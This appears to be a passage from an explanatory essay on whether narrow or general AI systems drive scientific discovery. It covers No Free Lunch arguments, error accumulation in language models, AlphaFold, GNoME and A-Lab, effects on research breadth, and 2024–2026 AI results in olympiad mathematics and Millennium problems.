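In the third column, each forecaster is right half the time, and no rule could do better, because the first two days give no information about the third. The last column assumes each day has an 80% chance of matching the day before, so "Same" is right 80% of the time and "Change" 20%. The theorem's condition doesn't hold in this column, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem.

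LeCun told Manyika that, because of No Free Lunch, a learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. The number is small compared with all possible tasks, but nearly all of those are patternless, and the learnable ones could still include almost everything anybody wants to know. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a sharper version of the theorem for search problems, where the aim is to find the best of many options. When the problems in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average only if shuffling the scores among the options always gives another problem in the set. They judge that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, a hill has slopes that lead to the top, and shuffling the heights of all its points would destroy those slopes.

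Wolpert cautions that knowing real problems are unevenly distributed is not enough to choose an algorithm. If wet and dry days usually alternated, the distribution would be just as uneven, but "Change" would do better. An algorithm does well only when its assumptions fit the problems it is given, so a defender of general learners has to show that one set of assumptions fits many different subjects.

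*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) offers evidence that it does, using the same measure of complexity as Legg and Hutter. At most one in 512 strings of a given length has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself, but real datasets compress very well. The team also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks found real patterns, although the tables lacked the spatial structure of photographs. GPT-3, an early language model, also strongly favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle many subjects.

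This also answers much of the paper's second argument. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. That would be decisive if every task had to be learned separately. But if tasks share structure, effort spent on one also helps with others, and the number of tasks matters less than how much they have in common. No theorem can settle how much the sciences share, so people have to find out by building and testing systems.

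### When tasks interfere

Training on one kind of task can improve a system's performance on another, which is called transfer, or worsen it, which is called negative transfer. A network with a single parameter *w* can show negative transfer. Suppose its error is (*w* − 1)² on task A and (*w* + 1)² on task B. Training on A alone moves *w* to 1 and removes the error on A, while training on B alone moves *w* to −1 and removes the error on B. Training on both leaves *w* at 0, with an error of 1 on each task, because moving *w* from there to reduce the error on one task increases it on the other.

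A second parameter would solve the problem if the network could use one for A and the other for B. Many large language models do something similar through expert routing. Parts of the network are split into groups of parameters called experts. A small component, the router, scores the experts for each piece of text and sends the text to the highest-scoring one or few. The model can then have a very large number of parameters and use only some of them at a time.

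Goldfeder and colleagues see routing as a sign that generality has limits, since models that use it achieve breadth through specialised parts. This is a reasonable account of the engineering, but it weakens their broader claim. They say that an AI system that folds both proteins and laundry will not match a protein specialist unless it develops specialised parts internally. If it can develop them, one system may have both a generalist's breadth and a specialist's skill. Containment depends on what the whole system can do, however its parameters divide the work.

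### The error-growth formula

The paper also gives a reason to doubt language models in particular. They produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and each token depends on those before it. Since 2023 LeCun has argued that their errors must therefore build up. If each token has the same independent chance *e* of spoiling the answer, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

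*P*(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

According to the formula, at any fixed error rate a long enough answer will almost certainly fail, although making errors ten times rarer allows answers about ten times as long. The formula's weak points are its assumptions that all tokens are equally risky, that errors are independent, and that no error can be corrected.

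Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute all three. They cite research in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context, and suggest counting errors mainly at these key tokens. If a long answer contained only 50 key tokens, a 1% error rate at each would give it a 61% chance of success, however long it was, provided the other tokens caused no errors. But this result requires the number of key tokens to level off as answers get longer. If they stay at 9% of the text, a 10,000-token answer has 900 of them, and the chance falls to about 0.01%. Arbuzov and colleagues only hypothesise that the number grows more slowly than the text, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model together.

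Their better reply is that models often detect and correct their own mistakes. A model cannot erase a token, but it can write that an earlier step was wrong and continue from a corrected version. If it repairs a share *c* of its errors in time, the formula becomes (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*n*. Over 1,000 steps with a 1% error rate, the chance of success is 0.004% without any correction, about 37% if the model repairs 90% of its errors, and about 90% if it repairs 99%.

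An automatic checker can do even better. If it reliably rejects every wrong step and the model tries again, 1,000 correct steps take about 1,010 attempts on average. LeCun accepts that programs and proofs allow this kind of checking. Such checking explains how AI could produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams reports that several proof-checking programs verified every step. With even one uncorrected error per million lines, the 17-million-line proof would have had about a 1 in 24 million chance of being entirely correct, according to the formula.

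However, correction is not guaranteed. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still treats early errors as the main structural weakness of models that write token by token, because the model cannot undo them. Uncorrected errors may also cause more errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which the chance of failure is multiplied by a constant factor at each step. With a factor of 1.01, an error rate of 0.1% would reach about 0.27% by the hundredth step, which is worse than LeCun's formula predicts. But the paper does not fit this model to data. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) also derives an exponential fall in accuracy, from the hypothesis that each step is less likely to be right than the last.

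The formula is therefore a poor guide to mathematics and programming, where a mistake can show up within seconds. It is a more serious warning for laboratory science, where an agent that misreads an early result might not find out until an experiment ends weeks later. By then it may have planned several more experiments based on that mistake.

### Fixed tasks and the choice of tasks

The paper's main scientific example is AlphaFold, which became extremely good at predicting protein structures by doing nothing else. Goldfeder and colleagues think a system with two jobs is highly unlikely to beat such a specialist at the specialist's one job. This is plausible if both systems have the same resources and plenty of data, but less clear when data are scarce. LeCun himself hopes that researchers will train a generic model on data from many sources and then adapt it to an experiment that has produced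 only a few measurements. In that case, the model would be useful because of its wider training.

The comparison also starts after people have chosen the task and how to score it, as they did in the search for halicin. A specialist's win gives no evidence about whether a specialist could have made those choices, which are the part of science Bensinger's argument is about.

LeCun is surprisingly close to Bensinger on that part. He told Manyika that a branch of science is defined by the level of abstraction at which it describes reality, and that much of science consists of finding a good representation. For instance, the planets' apparent backward movements became easy to explain once astronomers described the Earth as another planet going round the Sun. He expects AI systems to learn a hierarchy of such levels, with higher levels containing less detail and making longer-term predictions.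 But he says that deciding which level to use for a given problem "is a different story", and he does not explain how to decide.

LeCun expects people to keep making such choices for a long time, much as a doctoral supervisor suggests a topic to a student. He says AI systems may become better than people at solving individual problems, but people will still tell them what to work on. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise want engineers to design the coordination between specialists. People would still do the general reasoning, as in the halicin project. An AI system that took over the coordination would need much of the breadth that the specialists lack.

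Hassabis sets a higher standard for AGI. According to Kahn, he requires a system to have all the cognitive abilities of humans, including those of the greatest scientists, and he considers coming up with an important conjecture much harder than proving one. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not meet that standard, because Bernhard Riemann came up with the conjecture.

LeCun was not impressed by the proof either. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, reports his joke that an AI that still cannot drive is an odd kind of superintelligence. The remark is consistent with SAI, which must be able to learn anything people can do, including driving. It fits less well with his paper's slogan about proteins and laundry, which implies that we shouldn't expect an AI that proves theorems to drive as well.

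## AlphaFold: a scientific problem solved by a narrow system

AlphaFold, which LeCun and his co-authors use as their main scientific example, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, largely solved a problem that biologists had worked on for about fifty years. This is probably the best evidence that a narrow system can make a major contribution to science.

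### The protein-structure problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does, so biologists need the shape to study diseases and design drugs. Finding the sequence of amino acids is cheap because DNA encodes it, but finding the shape of one protein can take months or years of laboratory work and cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein (2026) in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. Biologists have determined the shape experimentally for fewer than 0.1% of the proteins whose sequences they know.

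Predicting the shape from the sequence would avoid most of this work, but a computer cannot try every possibility. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that a chain of only 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Checking them all at 10¹³ per second would take far longer than the age of the universe. Simulating the forces between the atoms also proved too demanding, even for proteins of moderate size.

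### How AlphaFold 2 works

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative to both approaches, a neural network that predicts a protein's final shape from its sequence without simulating how the protein folds.

Search programs first look through databases of billions of sequences for evolutionary relatives of the protein and line them up in a table, with a row for each relative and a column for each position in the chain. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one can spoil the fit between them, and the relatives that survive often have a compensating change in the other. Positions that tend to change together are therefore probably close together in the folded protein.

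A part of the network called the Evoformer then refines these clues. Alongside the table of sequences, it keeps a second table with an entry for every pair of positions, which describes how the two relate in space. Each of its 48 blocks uses the sequences to update the pairs and the pairs to guide its reading of the sequences. It also compares positions in groups of three, because the distances between them have to be consistent. For example, if A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 ångströms apart. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

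Finally, the structure module places the atoms. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and repeatedly moves and turns them into position. The pieces don't have to stay joined during this stage, so the module can adjust one section without moving the rest. The network also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. The program then feeds the result back through the whole network to improve it further.

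The network learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental structures that then covered around 100,000 different proteins. During training, a program lined up each predicted amino acid with the true one and penalised the network for how far all the atoms were from their correct positions, up to a maximum. The program also hid parts of the sequence table for the network to fill in, much as a language model learns by predicting text. To get more training data, Jumper and colleagues used one trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences. They then trained a new network on the most confident predictions and the experimental structures together. The main training run took about a week on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips, and fine-tuning took another four days.

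DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest held every two years since 1994, in which entrants predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet released. AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 Å in the position of the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry had a median error of 2.8 Å. These figures leave out the worst 5% of each prediction, which can hide real mistakes, but the same rule applied to every entry. On the contest's 100-point scale, winning teams had rarely averaged more than 40 before 2018. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 that year, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90, about the level that the assessors considered as accurate as an experiment.

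The network did more than memorise similar proteins. On 3,144 more recent protein chains without a close match in the training data, its median error was only 1.46 Å. It depends on evolutionary clues, however, and its accuracy falls substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences.

DeepMind released the first 365,000 predicted structures in a free database in July 2021. A year later, the database held more than 200 million, covering nearly every protein with a known sequence.

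### Why a narrow system was enough

Others had already defined the problem before DeepMind took it up as finding the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind's researchers then chose how to represent it, such as by treating amino acids as rigid pieces and comparing positions three at a time. As in the search for halicin, people had done the general reasoning in advance, so the network only had to learn how sequence relates to shape.

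CASP supplied a clear measure of success. John Moult, a co-founder of the contest, said in Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* that DeepMind had picked a problem where it could "show whether they succeeded or not in a clean way". Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, go further and call the problem's clear formulation and consistent testing the critical contribution. That may undervalue the network, since other teams had the same contest for decades without getting close to a solution. But DeepMind would have found it much harder to make progress without a reliable score.

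The training data also took a huge amount of human work to produce. The Protein Data Bank opened in the early 1970s, and since the 1990s researchers have had to deposit their structures there to publish. At $100,000 each, 100,000 structures would have cost about $10 billion. No company would likely have paid for such a dataset just to train one model.

Few scientific problems meet all these conditions, and even related problems in structural biology often do not. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, point out that biologists also want to know how a protein moves as it works and how it joins with other molecules. They write that neither question has a "clean computational statement".

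AlphaFold shows that solving an important scientific problem may not require general intelligence, even when experts have failed to solve it for decades. Not every hard scientific problem is therefore a test of AGI. But AlphaFold, like halicin, does not refute Bensinger's forecast, which concerns whole sciences.

### What people still had to do

Hill and Stein describe how the biochemist Andrea Pauli's group used AlphaFold's predictions to study the fusion of sperm and egg cells in zebrafish. The group knew that fertilisation required an egg protein called Bouncer, but not how Bouncer recognised sperm. A predicted structure for a little-known protein, Tmem81, led the researchers to suspect that it joined two other sperm proteins to form a complex that recognised Bouncer. Their experiments then supported this idea. AlphaFold supplied an essential clue, while people chose the question, worked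 out the possible mechanism and tested it.

Hill and Stein found almost no change in the number of experimental structures, although many biologists had also expected the predictions to replace experiments on protein structure. Researchers often use a predicted structure as a starting model when they interpret their measurements, which makes the experiments easier. Some of these experiments may no longer be necessary. Hill and Stein note that specialists may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for.

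Drug development has even more steps that a structure cannot replace. Researchers have to show that a protein matters in a disease, find a molecule that acts on it, study the molecule's effects in animals, and then test it in people. This usually takes 10 to 15 years. A structure helps mainly with the first two steps. Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug research on proteins whose structures AlphaFold was the first to reveal. Their data covered only three years after the release and left out unpublished work by drug companies, so a benefit may still appear.

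### AlphaFold's successors

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. According to Channing and Ghosh, it improved on existing methods for these interactions by at least 50%. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis*, sees the successive versions as part of a shift from narrow systems to more universal ones. AlphaFold 3 does handle more kinds of molecules, but its output is still a structure. It cannot read a paper or plan an experiment, so it remains in the narrow column of the grid by Morris and colleagues.

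In August 2026, Scientific American reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold 2, had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic, and other members had moved to other Google projects or to its drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. Moult was not surprised, because DeepMind had achieved what it set out to do, but he said a "whole string" of related problems remained, including how proteins change shape. Outside groups continue to extend the published models, and some developers have made AlphaFold a tool that general AI agents can call, which adds breadth without making AlphaFold itself more general.

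### GNoME and A-Lab: a weaker measure of success

DeepMind tried to repeat this success in materials science with GNoME, a system that predicts new crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) reported 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in an existing database. Of these, 381,000 remained stable when the comparison also included all the new structures.

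A crystal counts as stable here if no combination of other known materials with the same overall composition has a lower energy, so the result depends on which materials people already know. GNoME's finds removed at least 5,000 older entries from the list of stable materials, and Merchant and colleagues acknowledge that later discoveries could remove theirs. The test also doesn't show that anyone can make a material or would want to. Each CASP prediction could be checked against an experimental result, but most of GNoME's crystals existed only as calculations.

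*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024) examined a small random sample of GNoME's predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. In GNoME's defence, Channing and Ghosh report that outside researchers had already made 736 of the predicted materials. Some of the predictions were therefore right, but 736 is about 0.2% of 381,000. Nobody has tried to make most of the others, so we can infer little from this figure about how many were wrong.

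A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to make predicted materials. According to *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, it attempted 58 and reported 36 successes and 7 partial successes. Chemists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave disputed the results, concluding that none of the materials was new. One objection was that the predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, whereas in real materials different elements often share positions at random. A supposedly new compound could therefore be a known material with a slightly different mixture of elements.

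*Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* gives this objection some support. A computer search of an existing crystal database found close matches for all 43 materials within seconds. For instance, A-Lab's Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ closely resembled the known compound ZnCr₂O₄, with iron in place of some of the chromium. A close match does not always mean that two materials are the same, but two of the 43 were already in the database with the same composition.

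Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that people could have analysed the samples better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair defence of the robots, which did carry out dozens of syntheses, but it does not support the claim that the materials were new. Because the system had no reliable test of novelty, experts had to check the results themselves, which removed much of the benefit of automation.

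### Speeding science up or narrowing it

If narrow systems work best on problems with good data and clear measures, scientists may drift towards those problems. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, looked for this effect in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it identified about 311,000 (0.75%). Its labels agreed well with those of human experts.

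Another model turned each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, which act as coordinates, so papers on similar topics lie close together. For a sample of *n* papers with coordinates **p**₁ to **p**ₙ, the team found the central point **c** and measured the distance to the farthest paper:

**c** = (1/*n*) Σ **p**ᵢ

knowledge extent = max ‖**p**ᵢ − **c**‖

In each field, Hao and colleagues compared 1,000 random AI papers with 1,000 others and repeated this 1,000 times. Across all fields, the AI papers had a 4.63% smaller median extent. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were concentrating on popular results without building on each other's work. AI use was most common on topics with plentiful data, whereas a topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference.

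Individual scientists have good reasons to use AI. Those who used it published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, though Hao and colleagues could not fully establish that AI caused these differences.

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with an equal number of other papers, so it does not show that science as a whole covers fewer topics than before. The AI papers could even have added to the total range. The figure also depends on the single most distant paper in each sample, although a separate measure of how evenly papers were spread across topics gave a similar result.

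*When AI Meets Science* (2026) gives some evidence that sharing a method does not by itself make papers narrow in topic. In most fields, the five most popular topics' share of AI papers was about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. Papers that reported other methods showed no such concentration. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured whole fields and found that the variety of topics in physics and mathematics barely changed after language models came into wide use in 2022, but in the health and life sciences an existing decline became much steeper.

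AlphaFold allows a more direct test, because researchers can compare the proteins biologists studied before and after its release. Hill and Stein made this comparison, and so did Mohnen and Gans. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) also makes it.

| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Basic research on proteins with and without an experimental structure before AlphaFold 2 | Research on proteins without one rose by 15–40% relative to the rest |
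| Sun and colleagues | The share of experimental structures that were of novel proteins, before and after the release | The share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, then stopped falling; by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend |
| Mohnen and Gans | Experiments on proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts with more or less confidence | For fully covered proteins, new structures rose by 41% and follow-up structures by 64%, but first structures did not rise |

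Some of the disagreement comes from what the teams counted. The 41% rise concerns only the best-predicted proteins, so it is compatible with Hill and Stein's finding that the total number of experimental structures barely changed. The increase they did find was in papers about what proteins do. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that by 2025, papers that used structural information were about a fifth more likely than before to study genes with no experimental structure. Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that AlphaFold broadened the research that uses structures.

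The evidence on structural biology conflicts. Sun and colleagues found a move towards novel proteins, mainly where AlphaFold's predictions had high confidence, but Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first structures there. The teams define novelty differently, but that may not fully explain the difference in their findings.

Sun and colleagues also propose a general rule for when a tool widens research. For a project at distance *z* from existing knowledge, they divide the chance of success with the tool by the chance without it:

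*r*(*z*) = *h*_post(*z*) / *h*_pre(*z*)

Suppose a tool raises the chance of success from 60% to 66% on familiar proteins and from 5% to 20% on unfamiliar ones. The ratio is 1.1 for the familiar proteins and 4 for the unfamiliar ones, so researchers have more reason to explore. If the larger ratio were for the familiar proteins, researchers would have more reason to return to them. The rule omits some practical matters, such as how much credit a scientist gets for each kind of result, but it explains how AlphaFold could differ from the typical tool that Hao and colleagues studied. AlphaFold learned regularities that apply to proteins far from its training examples, whereas a tool that needs a lot of data on each new topic helps most where data is already plentiful.

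Even AlphaFold might narrow the data for its successors. Mohnen and Gans found that after its release, experimenters produced more structures of proteins in new shapes or bound to other molecules, but fewer of unfamiliar protein families and entirely new folds. This should help later systems learn how proteins move and bind, which AlphaFold 2 left open, but will give them fewer examples from the least explored parts of biology.

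## Mathematics: from specialist provers to general language models

The CASP contest scores predictions of protein structures only once every two years. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof as soon as it is written in a formal language, so developers can score as many attempts as they like. Google DeepMind used this automatic checking to build specialist provers, which in 2024 reached silver level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils. A year later, language models reached gold level with proofs written in ordinary English, and in 2026 such models began to settle famous open problems.

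### Lean and AlphaProof

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a prover can first write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*. It must then name a whole number whose double is 2*m* + 2*n*. Choosing *m* + *n* leaves only routine algebra. The prover could also choose *m* × *n*, which is a legal step, but the remaining equation is usually false and the attempt fails.

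Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches through proof steps much as AlphaZero searches through moves. The statements left to prove correspond to the board position, and Lean's check of the proof corresponds to the game's result. According to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof combines AlphaZero's learning algorithm with a language model already trained on text.

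People have written few proofs in Lean, so DeepMind first trained a version of its general model Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then spent weeks trying to prove or disprove millions of formal statements. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, training reinforced the steps that led to it, which prepared AlphaProof for harder problems. Even an inaccurate translation could be useful, since it still gave AlphaProof a definite statement to prove or disprove.

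AlphaGeometry 2, AlphaProof's companion system, combines a language model trained on computer-generated geometry problems with a program that deduces consequences by fixed rules. Before the 2024 contest, it could solve 83% of IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years.

### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

The IMO sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, people had to translate the problems into formal language before AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 could attempt them. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. It kept learning during the contest by proving variations of the problems it was working on. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translation. Its proof depended on adding a point not mentioned in the problem, which created several pairs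 of similar triangles. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, which concern counting and arrangement.

The total of 28 points was one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 human contestants won. Systems the next year did better with far less help.

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
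| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Form of the problems | Formal language, after people translated them | Ordinary language | Ordinary language |
| Time | From minutes to three days | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Markers | Two leading mathematicians, under IMO rules | The IMO's own coordinators | Three former medallists for each proof, hired by OpenAI |
| Preparation | Millions of formal problems and artificial geometry data | Extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions and general hints | Reinforcement learning with methods meant for many subjects |

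Both 2025 systems were reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working at length before they answer. Developers often train such models on problems that a program can mark. In the American contest AIME, for instance, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the program can reward working that ends in the right number. An olympiad proof, however, runs to several pages, and an expert may need hours to mark it.

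OpenAI's researchers said they had found a way to improve models on tasks that are hard to verify, but did not explain it in detail. They also let the model work for hours and follow several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google's model also explored many possible solutions at once before answering. Luong and Lockhart (2025) add in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google further trained it on theorem proving and other multi-step problems.

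Both models failed on the sixth problem, another combinatorics problem. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei of OpenAI suggested that such problems often need a leap of insight, whereas the models were better at long series of small steps. OpenAI's model used a great deal of computation on the problem and then gave no answer. The team welcomed this, because mathematicians had complained that earlier models produced convincing but wrong proofs when they failed.

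### How general the olympiad models were

OpenAI made the stronger claim. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes Wei as saying that the result did not come from a "narrow, task-specific methodology". Wei's colleague Noam Brown wrote that the model was not specific to the IMO. Brown, who had worked on programs for poker and the board game Diplomacy, told Sequoia Capital that such projects took years and produced systems that could do only one thing. For the olympiad, a core team of three made its final push in about two months, building on the work of many others at OpenAI. The team avoided Lean because people can reason informally about far more of the world than they can formalise.

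Google's model was less of a pure generalist. It began as a broad model, but Google prepared it for the contest with extra proofs, solutions and hints. The IMO confirmed that Google's answers were correct, but did not review the model or how Google had prepared it. OpenAI's claim about its methods also rests on its researchers' word.

Some evidence of breadth comes from outside the olympiad. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that an advanced version of Deep Think also performed at gold-medal level in a leading programming contest in September 2025. However, programming is fairly close to mathematics, and a computer can test its answers too. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, found that the public version of the model used background knowledge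 better and calculated more precisely than before, but showed limited creativity.

Little more than a year before OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, its team did not expect research results to follow quickly. Asked whether models would be solving Millennium problems in a year, Wei said that those problems were "still very far away". He explained that an olympiad problem takes a gifted student about an hour and a half, while a research result might take 1,500 hours and a Millennium problem can take whole careers.

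### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys them could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) concludes that such a flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop giving finite values, within a finite time.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found the solution. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* describes the model the agents ran on as more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has not released the model, so outsiders cannot test how broad its abilities are.

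According to OpenAI's own account, quoted at length in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the company set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents solved Navier–Stokes after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean and verify it. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, which would cost about $6.5 million at Astra's public prices. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

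Lean has verified the proof, but people still disagree about where its ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic for almost a year. They relied heavily on Claude and on OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, and that the two proofs differ significantly. But it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

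In *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, Popular AI (2026) found no evidence that the model had trained on the pair's private work. The article also noted, on 13 September, that the solution had not yet been accepted for the prize. By October, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) listed the problem among those AI agents had solved.

The dispute has more bearing on who deserves credit than on whether generality is needed, because Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied on broad language models. But it does make it harder to judge how independently the agents worked. Even if the agents saw none of the pair's work, the rumour gave OpenAI a reason to think a solution was within reach. Mathematicians working on a famous problem rarely have such a reason.

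### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven, with very little human guidance after people had chosen the problems.

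The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of papers have computer-checkable proofs. Readers have to find the mistakes in the rest, which can be as small as the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts the next day.

The best-known result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which does have a Lean version. In a unique game, many variables each take one of *k* values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If all the constraints can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and following the links. The conjecture is that the problem becomes much harder when only nearly all of them can hold: for any small number *ε*, there is some *k* for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where a share of at least 1 − *ε* of the constraints can hold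 together from games where at most *ε* can. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

The proof matters well beyond such games. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) explains that even slightly beating the standard approximations is now known to be NP-hard for many optimisation problems. It also reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. This counts against the idea that language models only recombine known arguments, although people had formulated the conjecture.

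### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. If true, it limits how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from its expected value.

The human contribution here was probably larger than in OpenAI's October results. Alpöge is an expert in number theory and guided the approach until Claude moved ahead of him near the end. Claude is a general model that many people also use to write software and documents. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper. Mathematicians therefore had to rely on computers to check the proof.

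Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds:

1. The statement is correct. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves the right statement. Volunteers put the Mathlib statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
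4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted an exported copy that could not run any malicious code.

The first ground depends on human judgement, because a checker can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but people have to decide whether that statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently by other programmers, checked the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results behind them and found no errors. Rubinstein also confirmed a version posted on 25 November that cut the proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000.

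Explaining the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims but does not yet prove any of them outright. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted on 25 November that the proof still had neither a complete explanation for human readers nor recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes.

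### Calculations in theoretical physics

Theoretical physics uses a lot of mathematics but has no equivalent of Lean for most of its arguments. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao et al., February 2025) found that the models of the time failed on most of its research-level problems. *TheoPhysEval* shows how much had changed by October 2026.

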